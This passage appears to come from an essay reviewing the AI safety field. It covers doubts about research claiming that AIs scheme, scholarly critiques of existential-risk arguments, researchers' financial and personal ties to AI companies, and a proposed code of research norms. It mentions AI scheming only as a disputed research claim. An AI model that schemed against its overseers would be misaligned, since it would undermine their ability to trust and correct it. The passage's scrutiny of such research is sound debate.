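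A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares studies of scheming AIs with the attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. In defence of such studies, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years at the frontier of AI. That is a fair excuse for a test of a model that will soon be out of date, but a weak one for a general claim that AIs scheme, which should still be worth checking a year later.

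Critics of AI risk have also been slow to publish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the opposing case rigorously, though the media often report it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, have since reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions actually use AI.

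### Too close to the companies?

In 2000 the institute's founders hoped to build a superintelligence themselves. Many of their intellectual descendants now work for companies trying to build one, or depend on people who work there. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears that utilitarians at these companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs.

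The ties are easy to document. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser there. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. These ties don't prove that anybody has softened a finding, and Transformer's sources generally thought people acted in good faith. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so money doesn't keep everyone quiet. But a former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. He said researchers avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication.

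Safety researchers can't easily avoid dealing with AI companies, because the companies own the models they need to study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would have researchers publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work. The code would help most with work that researchers are free to publish. It would not have let outsiders check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
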